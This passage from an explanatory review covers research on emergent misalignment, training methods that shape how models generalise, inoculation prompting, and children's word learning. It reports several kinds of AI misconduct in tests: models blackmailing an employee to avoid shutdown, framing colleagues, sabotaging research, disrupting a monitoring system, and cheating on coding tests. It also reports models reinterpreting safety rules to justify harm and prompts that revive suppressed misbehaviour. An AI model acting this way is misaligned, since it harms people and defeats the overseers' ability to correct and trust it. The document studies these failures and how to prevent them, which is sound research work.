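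They also compared fine-tuning with two ways of using a prompt to make a model act badly. The table gives averages for four models on the unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts.

| Method | Correlation between distance and harmfulness | Average harmfulness, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| An instruction to be evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight examples of evil answers in the prompt | +0.43 | 17.5 |

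Only fine-tuning produced misbehaviour that consistently faded with distance. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a fine-tuned model has not simply adopted a general evil persona. However, the averages combine very different results from individual models. With an instruction to be evil, the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma.

### What defenders of the persona account can say

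A test prompt's distance from the training prompts predicts whether the model's behaviour on it will change, but not how. Wang and colleagues wrote both correct and incorrect answers to the same training questions, so any test prompt was equally far from the training prompts in both cases. Only the incorrect answers caused misalignment. Something about the answers must therefore determine the kind of change, possibly the character or intention they convey. Distance could then determine how strongly the change affects the response to a given prompt.

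A character can also depend on context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20 per cent that involved fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of answers were misaligned, and they went beyond bad recipes. The researchers suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts. This fits the results on distance, and also the more even effect of an instruction to be evil, which applies equally to every prompt. But conditional personas make the persona account harder to test, because they could explain almost any pattern of misbehaviour. The account needs a way to predict which contexts will trigger a persona, and the distance measure may be one.

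The persona account may also explain the drop from changing the format. Giving a worried blood donor false information suggests a careless or malicious adviser, but a wrong condition in a function looks like an ordinary bug, so the two versions provide different evidence about character even though they contain the same error. This explanation is less convincing for the unpopular tastes, because a function that returns "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos" still shows much the same taste.

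Li and colleagues also found that training Olmo on bad medical advice and on insecure code shifted it in unrelated internal directions, with a cosine of −0.04, where 1 would mean identical. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, at 0.77. This is harder to explain if, as earlier work suggested, models trained on different bad data all shift in nearly the same direction, possibly that of a single evil persona. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3 per cent.

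Nadaf reports a similarity of 0.90 between three independently trained models, but all three were trained on advice, so his result doesn't contradict Li's. It now looks unlikely that every misaligned model shares a single evil persona. The persona account could still be right if there are several bad characters, each suggested by different data, though Marks and colleagues themselves say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain.

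### Training runs and starting points

Zhang and colleagues varied how the size of the training steps changed over time, hoping that some runs would find a narrow solution, in which the model learns to give risky financial advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects. No run learned the financial data as well as the others while staying clearly better aligned elsewhere. Generally, the better a model fitted its harmful data, the more misaligned it became on other subjects. This is consistent with the idea that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. But they tried only standard step-size schedules, on one model and one dataset, and none of the schedules rewarded the model for limiting what it learned to financial advice.

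Researchers also trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, as expected, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Since a good chemistry answer is not evidence of malice, some apparent emergent misalignment may instead be a weakening of earlier safety training, which can happen when a developer fine-tunes a model on almost anything.

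Pretraining still had some influence on the models' behaviour after fine-tuning, much as early goals persisted in the maze agents. On the two larger sets of test questions, the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores correlated with those of the pretrained model at about 0.3. The model's internal activity on a question before the harmful fine-tuning predicted between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in scores afterwards. Like Li's result, this shows that the misbehaviour is partly predictable. Neither the starting model nor the data determines it alone, since the same model misbehaved on different questions after training on different datasets.

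### One rate or eight

Some disagreements about the cause may come from differences in measurement. Most researchers still use the original eight questions, or a slightly longer list, and report a single rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) instead scores eight behaviours separately: deception, sycophancy, hallucination, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, hostility to humans, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its benchmark has 3,202 test items and leaves out any about the subject of the fine-tuning.

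If a model shows some behaviour at a rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its score is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

The score is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a model that goes from deceiving in 50 per cent of cases to 60 per cent scores 0.2, because its rate rose by 10 percentage points out of a possible 50.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. The average score over all behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models changed least, but that may not mean they are safer, because the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability, since its results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following fell by nearly 7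 percentage points.

The old single rate predicted the overall size of the change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but predicted poorly which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Training on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced an average score of 0.00 on the original eight questions across the eight models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18. A researcher using only those questions would have concluded that the training had no effect. The variation in which behaviours changed is also further evidence against a single evil persona common to all cases.

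Choices about measurement and training data also affect the results. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which the same answers gave substantially different misalignment rates under a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that this depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the two datasets. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They conclude that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied.

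### From economics to criminal justice

Narrow training can change behaviour in unrelated tasks even if none of the examples is harmful. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 questions about economics and had a language model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

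The models' views shifted on subjects the training had not covered, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning model moved 0.19 to the right on average and the left-leaning one 0.17 to the left. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Training on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved a model almost as far left as training on left-leaning economics did. Gemma 3 12B shifted less, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

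Language models did most of the scoring, but Graham and colleagues found the same pattern when the tested models had to choose between two fixed answers. Results on an independent opinion survey also moved slightly in the expected directions. General ability did not change, so the shift was not a side effect of damage to the model.

The persona account can explain this. In pretraining text, people who favour free markets also tend to hold certain views on crime and the environment, so evidence of one opinion is evidence of the others. The details suggest that models take on specific characters more than they move to the right in general. For example, a model trained on a snobbish preference for classical music gave conservative answers about transgender people but moved to the left on the environment.

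However, adopting a character doesn't seem to explain all of the change. The right-leaning models also became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to prefer starboard to port, which is easier to explain as an association between words. When the researchers asked leading questions designed to draw out extreme views, the right-leaning economics model also became more extreme on the left-wing questions, from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1. A consistent conservative would not do this, so the model may also have become more willing to go along with whatever a leading question suggested.

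Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. On new economics questions, the prompted examples produced most of the slant that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, they usually shifted the model's answers in the same direction but much less, and they did not produce the most extreme answers. Prompting a model with a few training examples and asking it about something else takes little compute, so developers can use it as a preview before training. But the preview can miss serious problems, such as the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, which neither this team nor Betley and colleagues could reproduce by putting examples in a prompt.

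## Which ways of teaching make models generalise as intended?

When a model generalises badly from a set of examples, a developer can add more, but examples of the same kind usually fit the same unintended rules. The developer can also have the assistant explain its choices in the examples, train the model on a description of the character the assistant should have, or reword the requests so that a bad reply is no longer evidence of a bad assistant.

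Anthropic compared the first two options after a failure in its 2025 Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, the model handles an organisation's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Claude and other companies' models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

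### Refusals with and without reasons

The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and could achieve it unethically, for example by sabotaging a rival AI system. The researchers kept about 10,000 replies in which the assistant behaved well and fine-tuned the model on them. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

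They then generated new replies under an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within society's rules. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned from the replies alone. In these replies, the assistant still declined to misbehave but explained why in more detail. In one, it objected that managers were using an unfair measure to compare it with another system. But it noted that altering the figures would be falsifying records, and planned to object through the proper channels. Training on the best set of such replies cut misconduct to about 3 per cent.

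Giving reasons for a behaviour can help narrow down which rule it follows. An assistant that declines to sabotage a rival system may care about honesty, or it may only have learned to leave rival systems alone. A refusal without a reason fits both explanations. A refusal that appeals to honesty is much more likely to come from an assistant that cares about honesty.

The improvement may have another explanation. The first set of replies came from the model's ordinary behaviour, and the model already behaved well in 78 per cent of the test dilemmas, so it may have had little to learn from them. The extra instruction also changed more than the reasons. A set of equally careful replies that explained something other than ethics would help separate these effects.

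### Advice about a power grid

The most efficient examples looked quite unlike the test, because in them a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10 per cent of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, because the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to make approval faster.

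The table gives the average misconduct in the three test dilemmas. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Examples added to training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
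| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, and used about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour.

The advice format did little by itself. To produce these examples, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it and wrote an answer. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how its models should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the revision of the question, misconduct was 2 per cent, within the margin of error of the result for the full process. When they skipped the rewriting of the answer, it was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no advice at all. The content of the answers therefore mattered a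 great deal, but rewriting could have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons for them, so this result doesn't show that the reasons alone made the difference.

Training a model on near-copies of a test also stops the test from being a good warning sign of misbehaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like these and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

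Variety in training helped even when it seemed irrelevant to the task. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools the model never needed, and more varied background instructions, to ordinary harmful requests. Misconduct in the test dilemmas then fell somewhat faster during training, perhaps because the model was less likely to learn safe behaviour only for plain conversations.

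### Documents and stories about a character

A developer can also describe the assistant it wants before showing any examples of the assistant at work. Anthropic had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. It trained a pretrained model on these, then on ordinary chats. With a large collection that emphasised the stories, blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. (The starting rate is higher than 22 per cent because these models had much lighter chat training and the figure covers blackmail alone.)

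Format mattered here too, as models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information written as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has learned to take facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up. They also added about 12,000 stories that narrated the thoughts of characters who handled criticism and difficult conversations calmly, and misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They don't know whether the characters had to be calm or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

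The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but the model had not fully taken on the character. It gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so some of what it had learned was facts about Claude that it did not apply to itself.

A smaller experiment shows more clearly that documents describing an assistant's values can determine which rule a model learns from examples that fit more than one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on such documents. The assistant liked affordable things in the first copy's documents and American things in the second's. Both copies then trained on identical chats about cheese, in which the assistant's preferences fit both values. For instance, it preferred cream cheese to Brie, and cream cheese is both cheaper and more American. Afterwards, the first copy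 preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

The same method worked on dilemmas about self-preservation. Li and colleagues wrote a specification that explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They compared training on documents plus example chats with training on chats that included written reasoning, without the documents. Misconduct in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 68 to 5 per cent with the documents and to 48 per cent without them. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 54 to 7 per cent with the documents and to 14 per cent without them. Neither the documents alone nor the chats alone came close to the combined result. With up to 80,000 example chats, though, training Qwen3 only on chats with reasoning cut misconduct to nearly zero, so enough demonstrations can sometimes make up for a missing explanation,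 at least on this test.

### What fills a gap in safety training

Kutasov and colleagues propose that a model returns to its pretraining habits where its safety training has gaps. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. The blackmail test gives the model tools and a dramatic plot that resembles the opening of a science-fiction story, and in many such stories the AI turns on people. The proposal also fits well with the finding that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if some of its safety training applied only to the character called Claude.

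The success of the stories is limited evidence that a lack of such stories caused the misconduct. Good stories could also reduce misconduct that came from somewhere else, such as reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The researchers think reinforcement learning is an unlikely source, because further reinforcement learning lowered misconduct in their experiments. But they ran that training on tasks meant to make the model harmless, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of coding tasks.

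A better test changes what the model reads about AI and keeps everything else fixed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs increased misconduct, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut it from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The company trained a model similar to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents from the same collection, then on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. Stories about good and bad AIs had the expected effects on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. On realistic tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither kind of story made a significant difference on average. On one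 test of concern for people's welfare, the model trained on stories about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on stories about good AIs.

These results show that better stories are not enough by themselves, but they don't refute Anthropic's explanation, because OpenAI used different documents and deliberately left out safety training. If the explanation is right, changing the pretraining documents should mainly affect situations that safety training doesn't cover. Misconduct should also be rarer in dilemmas that don't resemble any familiar story, even when they give the model the same incentive. An experiment could check both predictions by separately varying whether safety training covers a situation and how closely the situation resembles a familiar story.

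Anthropic designed the training and the evaluations in *Teaching Claude Why*, and its models wrote the training data. The researchers could see the test results while deciding which datasets to develop, so some of the improvement may be specific to those tests. The results from Qwen and Llama make it less likely that the method depends on Claude, but those results also came from Anthropic and a fellowship programme it runs. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

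### Rules and reasons in a written specification

Developers also have to decide whether their written specifications should teach clear rules or sound judgement. Li and colleagues attribute some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution to a disagreement about this choice. Detailed rules are meant to cover more cases and leave less to interpretation.

Askell and Carlsmith prefer judgement to rules in *Claude's Constitution*, but they describe the case for rules fairly. Rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot. They don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make it harder for a user to argue a model into bad behaviour. Rules are also easy to test. OpenAI, for example, writes prompts aimed at particular clauses of its Model Spec and checks whether the replies comply.

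One argument for explaining values to a model is that if it knows why a rule exists, it may be able to work out what to do when the rule doesn't apply or would defeat its own purpose. Askell and Carlsmith also worry about what a model infers from an unexplained rule. Suppose training makes it recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might conclude that it is the sort of assistant that puts protecting itself first, and behave accordingly elsewhere. Emergent misalignment raises the same concern, because training models on bad code also changed their behaviour on tasks unrelated to code.

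The disagreement is partly one of degree. Claude's constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on giving significant help with biological weapons, because its approach is to use firm rules where mistakes would be very serious. Adding rules doesn't remove the need for judgement. Researchers at Anthropic found contradictions and ambiguities in a model specification they assessed, and a model has to resolve these somehow.

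Li and colleagues tested the two approaches with three specifications that shared the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many narrower ones. The second and third were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for all three. Both longer versions reduced misconduct in the self-preservation dilemmas.

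The main difference was in how often models reinterpreted a safety policy so that it seemed to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 per cent of the time with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the narrower rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. These results favour explanations when a model has a motive to bend the rules. They don't show that explanations work better for ordinary instructions, such as how long an answer should be, where the user may want only a precise rule.

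### Asking for the behaviour one doesn't want

Sometimes a developer can't easily get good examples. For instance, a set of programs may be useful for teaching a model to code even though many of them cheat on their tests. Inoculation prompting keeps the programs but changes the requests they are paired with in training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Inoculation Prompting* as follows:

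1. Find the unwanted behaviour in the training data, such as code that works only for the one test in the request.
2. Add a sentence to each request that asks for this behaviour, for example by telling the model to write code that passes the given test but fails on any other input.
3. Fine-tune the model on the new requests with the original replies.
4. Remove the sentence when people use the model.

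In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B entirely on programs that cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. It had presumably learned to follow requests and write valid code without learning to cheat by default. The method also reduced flattery in a mathematics tutor, toxicity in replies to Reddit posts, and a model's habit of rating restaurant reviews more highly if they mentioned ambience. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in a particular programming language, were much less effective.

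Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the same idea independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time, but when only the Spanish examples included the added sentence, it reliably answered in French.

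The single sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, one containing insecure code, one containing cheating on tasks, and one containing only unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. The same reasoning explains why insecure code did less damage when the user had requested it for teaching purposes.

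### Why the request might help

Tan and colleagues suggest that the added sentence makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model answers in Spanish 1 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 99), and training continues until it does so 99 per cent of the time (odds of 99 to 1). Training has multiplied the odds by 99 × 99, or 9,801.

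Now suppose the added sentence already makes the model answer in Spanish 95 per cent of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. Training only has to raise the odds to 99 to 1, a factor of about 5.2. Without the sentence, the odds start at 1 to 99. If they rise by the same factor, they reach about 1 to 19, and the model answers in Spanish only about 5 per cent of the time. The sentence doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those in full.

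This explanation predicts that a prompt which elicits the behaviour more strongly before training will inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found this in four of the five cases they examined, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The reverse also seems to hold. Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to be ruthless before examples of good behaviour, which made the good behaviour more surprising, and training then reduced misconduct more than it did without the instruction.

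The fifth case doesn't fit, because inoculation worked on the original Qwen 2 model even though no prompt made it cheat. That model had not been through instruction tuning, so it may have learned during training to connect the request with the cheating. If so, inoculation can also work by teaching a model to misbehave when given a certain kind of prompt, and anyone who supplies such a prompt can still get the behaviour. Inoculation might also make good habits depend on the prompt. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish made the model learn capitals less well, though this didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model.

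Small changes in wording can matter too. For the mathematics tutor, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

### Mixed results in reinforcement learning

The two original papers studied only fine-tuning on fixed replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, so asking it to cheat may lead it to cheat more. Anthropic still found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent in its own training (cited in *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

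*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce Anthropic's work with open models. They gave the models programming tasks with three built-in ways to cheat. Most models learned to cheat, but broader misalignment appeared inconsistently. Two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, learned the cheats from training documents and then framed a colleague in 15 to 65 per cent of trials of one test, depending on the run. But they gave misaligned answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions less than 4 per cent of the time.

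They then trained the smaller Olmo model six times with different prompts, ranging from a request to cheat to an instruction not to. It learned to cheat every time, and soonest when the prompt asked for it. On two tests, framing a colleague and disrupting a monitoring system, runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misconduct, the opposite of the intended effect. This is weak evidence against the method, because each prompt had only one run and the training settings probably limited misalignment in every run. Still, it means other developers can't assume they will get Anthropic's results.

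### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

More seriously, the unwanted behaviour can return. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When a question used the same formatting as those answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate to almost zero in most runs. But when they used that prompt again after training, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent.

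Less obvious prompts had a similar effect. In some runs, the model also called itself Hitler after "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers after "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Models trained on insecure code for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time after a prompt about preparing class materials.

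Anthropic's use of inoculation differs from these experiments because its models learn from replies they write themselves, with their reasoning included. Dubiński and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. The opposite instruction no longer triggered misalignment, but the exact training prompt still did in about 12 per cent of answers, compared with about 22 per cent when another model had written the training replies. Including reasoning also reduced this misalignment but did not eliminate it.

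Other remedies leave similar triggers. After training on examples that were 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent helpful chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt asked for answers formatted like code, the rate was 25 per cent. A developer who checked only the usual questions would have concluded that the helpful chats had solved the problem.

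Inoculating models earlier in training has not avoided this either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark settings where misbehaviour was acceptable. Later, ordinary prompts that mentioned a quarantine raised misalignment from 21 to 51 per cent on tests close to the training data. Prompts that negated the original wording often brought the misalignment back too.

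### Clean examples and removable weights

Standard inoculation adds the inoculation prompt to every training example, so no example shows the model what to do without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) include a few clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In their main experiments, 5 per cent of the examples were clean. They repeated these to make up a quarter of training and paired them with varied prompts, including some that told the model not to misbehave. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

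In all six of their experiments, the unwanted behaviour then appeared less often under unrelated prompts than after standard inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Mistakenly sorting a bad example into the clean set did much more damage than giving a clean example an unnecessary inoculation prompt, so a developer should leave doubtful cases out of the clean set. The models could still misbehave when someone explicitly asked them to.

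Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. They first train this inoculation adapter on examples of the unwanted behaviour alone. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. Users can't recreate the training conditions with a prompt, because those conditions depended on the discarded weights.

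The method also works when no prompt can elicit the behaviour. In one experiment, the training replies were French text written in a letter-shifting code that the model could not produce on request. Models trained with an inoculation adapter learned to answer in French without reliably learning the code, even though they never saw an ordinary French word during this training. Inoculation prompting did not prevent models from learning the code.

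In three experiments where inoculation prompting left surprising triggers, the basic adapter added none that the researchers could detect. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new triggers, though the researchers describe this as weak evidence. The basic adapter kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did, and versions that kept more of it brought back some triggers. Across all nine experiments, the adapters gave the best trade-offs on average, but the results were too uncertain to show how large the advantage was.

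Both kinds of inoculation can target only unintended behaviour that the developer has already noticed, because a prompt has to describe the behaviour and an adapter has to learn it from examples.

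## How do children learn what a word covers, and how do models differ?

Children often learn roughly what a word covers from one or two examples, even though those examples fit many possible meanings. Developers may need thousands of examples, and documents explaining them, to teach a model the rule they intend.

W. V. O. Quine described the difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits a people whose language is unrelated to any the linguist knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests the guess by saying "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears and seeing whether people agree. But "gavagai" could instead mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". People would then agree on exactly the same occasions, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

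A child learning a first language has the same problem, with no other language to translate into. Yet even two- and three-year-olds do well at it, as Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, and they rarely need to be told what a word does not cover. In a 1978 experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, an adult pointed to two trays, one blue and one olive green, and asked children for the "chromium" one, "not the blue one". Many children worked out that "chromium" meant olive green, and about half still remembered the word around five weeks later.

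### What children assume about a new word

Psychologists explain this success partly by biases that make children more likely to think of some meanings than others. For example, children tend to assume that a new word names a whole object. Ellen Markman and Gwyneth Wachtel (1988) found that three-year-olds who heard a new word for an unfamiliar object took it to name the whole thing, even if one part stood out. When the children already had a name for the object, they more often took the new word to name a part.

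That second result fits another bias, mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each thing has only one name. In Markman and Wachtel's best-known test, a child sees a familiar object, such as a cup, and an unfamiliar one. An adult asks for "the dax", and the child usually hands over the unfamiliar object. The child may be assuming that cups have only one name, or reasoning that a speaker who wanted the cup would probably have said "cup". Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, note that both explanations predict the same choice, which makes them hard to tell apart.

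Mutual exclusivity can also mislead children. "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" all apply to the same pet, so a child who never accepted a second name could learn only one of them. The bias seems to depend on experience, since bilingual children hear two names for most things and generally show it less. But *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025) describes the overall evidence on bilingual children as unclear.

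Children also rely on shape. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) showed two- and three-year-olds a small U-shaped wooden object, called it a "dax" and asked which other objects were daxes. The children mostly chose objects with the same shape, even if the size or material was different. Shape is a good guide to what "cup" covers but a poor guide to what "wood" covers. Smith and others later taught 17-month-olds the names of several categories based on shape, and the infants began to use shape for other new names too. This suggests that children learn at least part of this shape bias, and that it concerns names in particular, unlike the maze agents' preference for shape.

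Finally, children pay attention to what a speaker is looking at and trying to do. In a study by Michael Tomasello and Michelle Barton (1994), an adult said, "Let's glip the doll," performed one action and said, "Oops!", then performed a different action and said, "There!" Children took "glip" to mean the second action, even though the first came sooner after the word. Dare Baldwin found that when 18-month-olds heard a new word while looking at one object, they checked where the speaker was looking and attached the word to the object the speaker was looking at. Some psychologists think simpler shifts of attention explain these results. If children do infer purposes, they later use the same ability to find loopholes.

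### Three dalmatians

These biases still leave several meanings open. If someone points to a dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean "dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", all of which name whole objects. If the speaker then calls two more dalmatians "fep", all three meanings still fit, but most people would suspect that the word means "dalmatian".

Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with the size principle. Suppose that whoever gives the examples picks them at random from the things the word covers. If a meaning covers *K* things, the probability of picking any particular one is 1/*K*, and the probability of a particular series of *n* examples is

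P(examples | meaning) = (1/*K*)^*n*.

Suppose "dalmatian" covers 10 animals and "dog" covers 100, and the learner starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of "dog" because people use that word more often. A given dalmatian has a 1 in 10 chance of being the example if the word means "dalmatian", and a 1 in 100 chance if it means "dog". One example therefore multiplies the odds for "dalmatian" by 10, which makes them even. Three examples multiply the starting odds by 1,000, which makes them 100 to 1 for "dalmatian".

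No example has ruled out "dog", but if the word meant "dog", we would expect to have seen a poodle or a terrier by now. The learner is considering how likely these examples were to be chosen under each meaning, whereas with plus and quus the learner considered only how well each rule predicted the answer to a given sum.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this with adults and with three- and four-year-olds. They gave a made-up name to one object or to three, then asked which other objects had the same name. The objects were animals, vegetables and vehicles. The table shows how often people extended the name, averaged over the three categories, and uses animals as examples.

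| Who learned, and from what | To the same narrow kind (other dalmatians) | To the wider kind (other dogs) | To the broad category (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three examples of one narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one example | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three examples of one narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

In the experiment with children shown here, the adult named the single object three times, so children who saw one object heard the word as often as those who saw three. The children were therefore counting different objects rather than repetitions of the word. When the three examples were different kinds of dog, children extended the name to other dogs 75 per cent of the time. Children were also less likely than adults to extend a name from one dalmatian to all dogs. People may therefore acquire a strong initial preference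 for "dog" as they learn how others use words.

Later experiments complicated this account. In *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011), children who knew more about the categories narrowed the meaning less, which the size principle doesn't predict. John Spencer and colleagues found that when people saw the examples one at a time, they narrowed the meaning less after three examples than after one. In *Still Suspicious* (2018), Lewis and Frank ran 12 versions of the experiment with 50 participants each. They reproduced both the original effect and the reversal, and traced the difference to the order of the trials. When the trials with one example came first, three examples narrowed the meaning by more than one standard deviation, even if people saw them one at a time. When the trials with three examples came first, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed, probably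 because participants still had the three earlier dalmatians in mind when they saw the single one.

### Who chose the examples

The size principle applies only if someone chose the examples to illustrate the word. Suppose a father walks through a park with his daughter and names each dog they meet. The first three happen to be dalmatians, and he calls each one a "fep". He would have used the same word for them whether it meant "dalmatian" or "dog". The examples therefore give no evidence about which meaning is right, and the odds stay at 10 to 1 for "dog".

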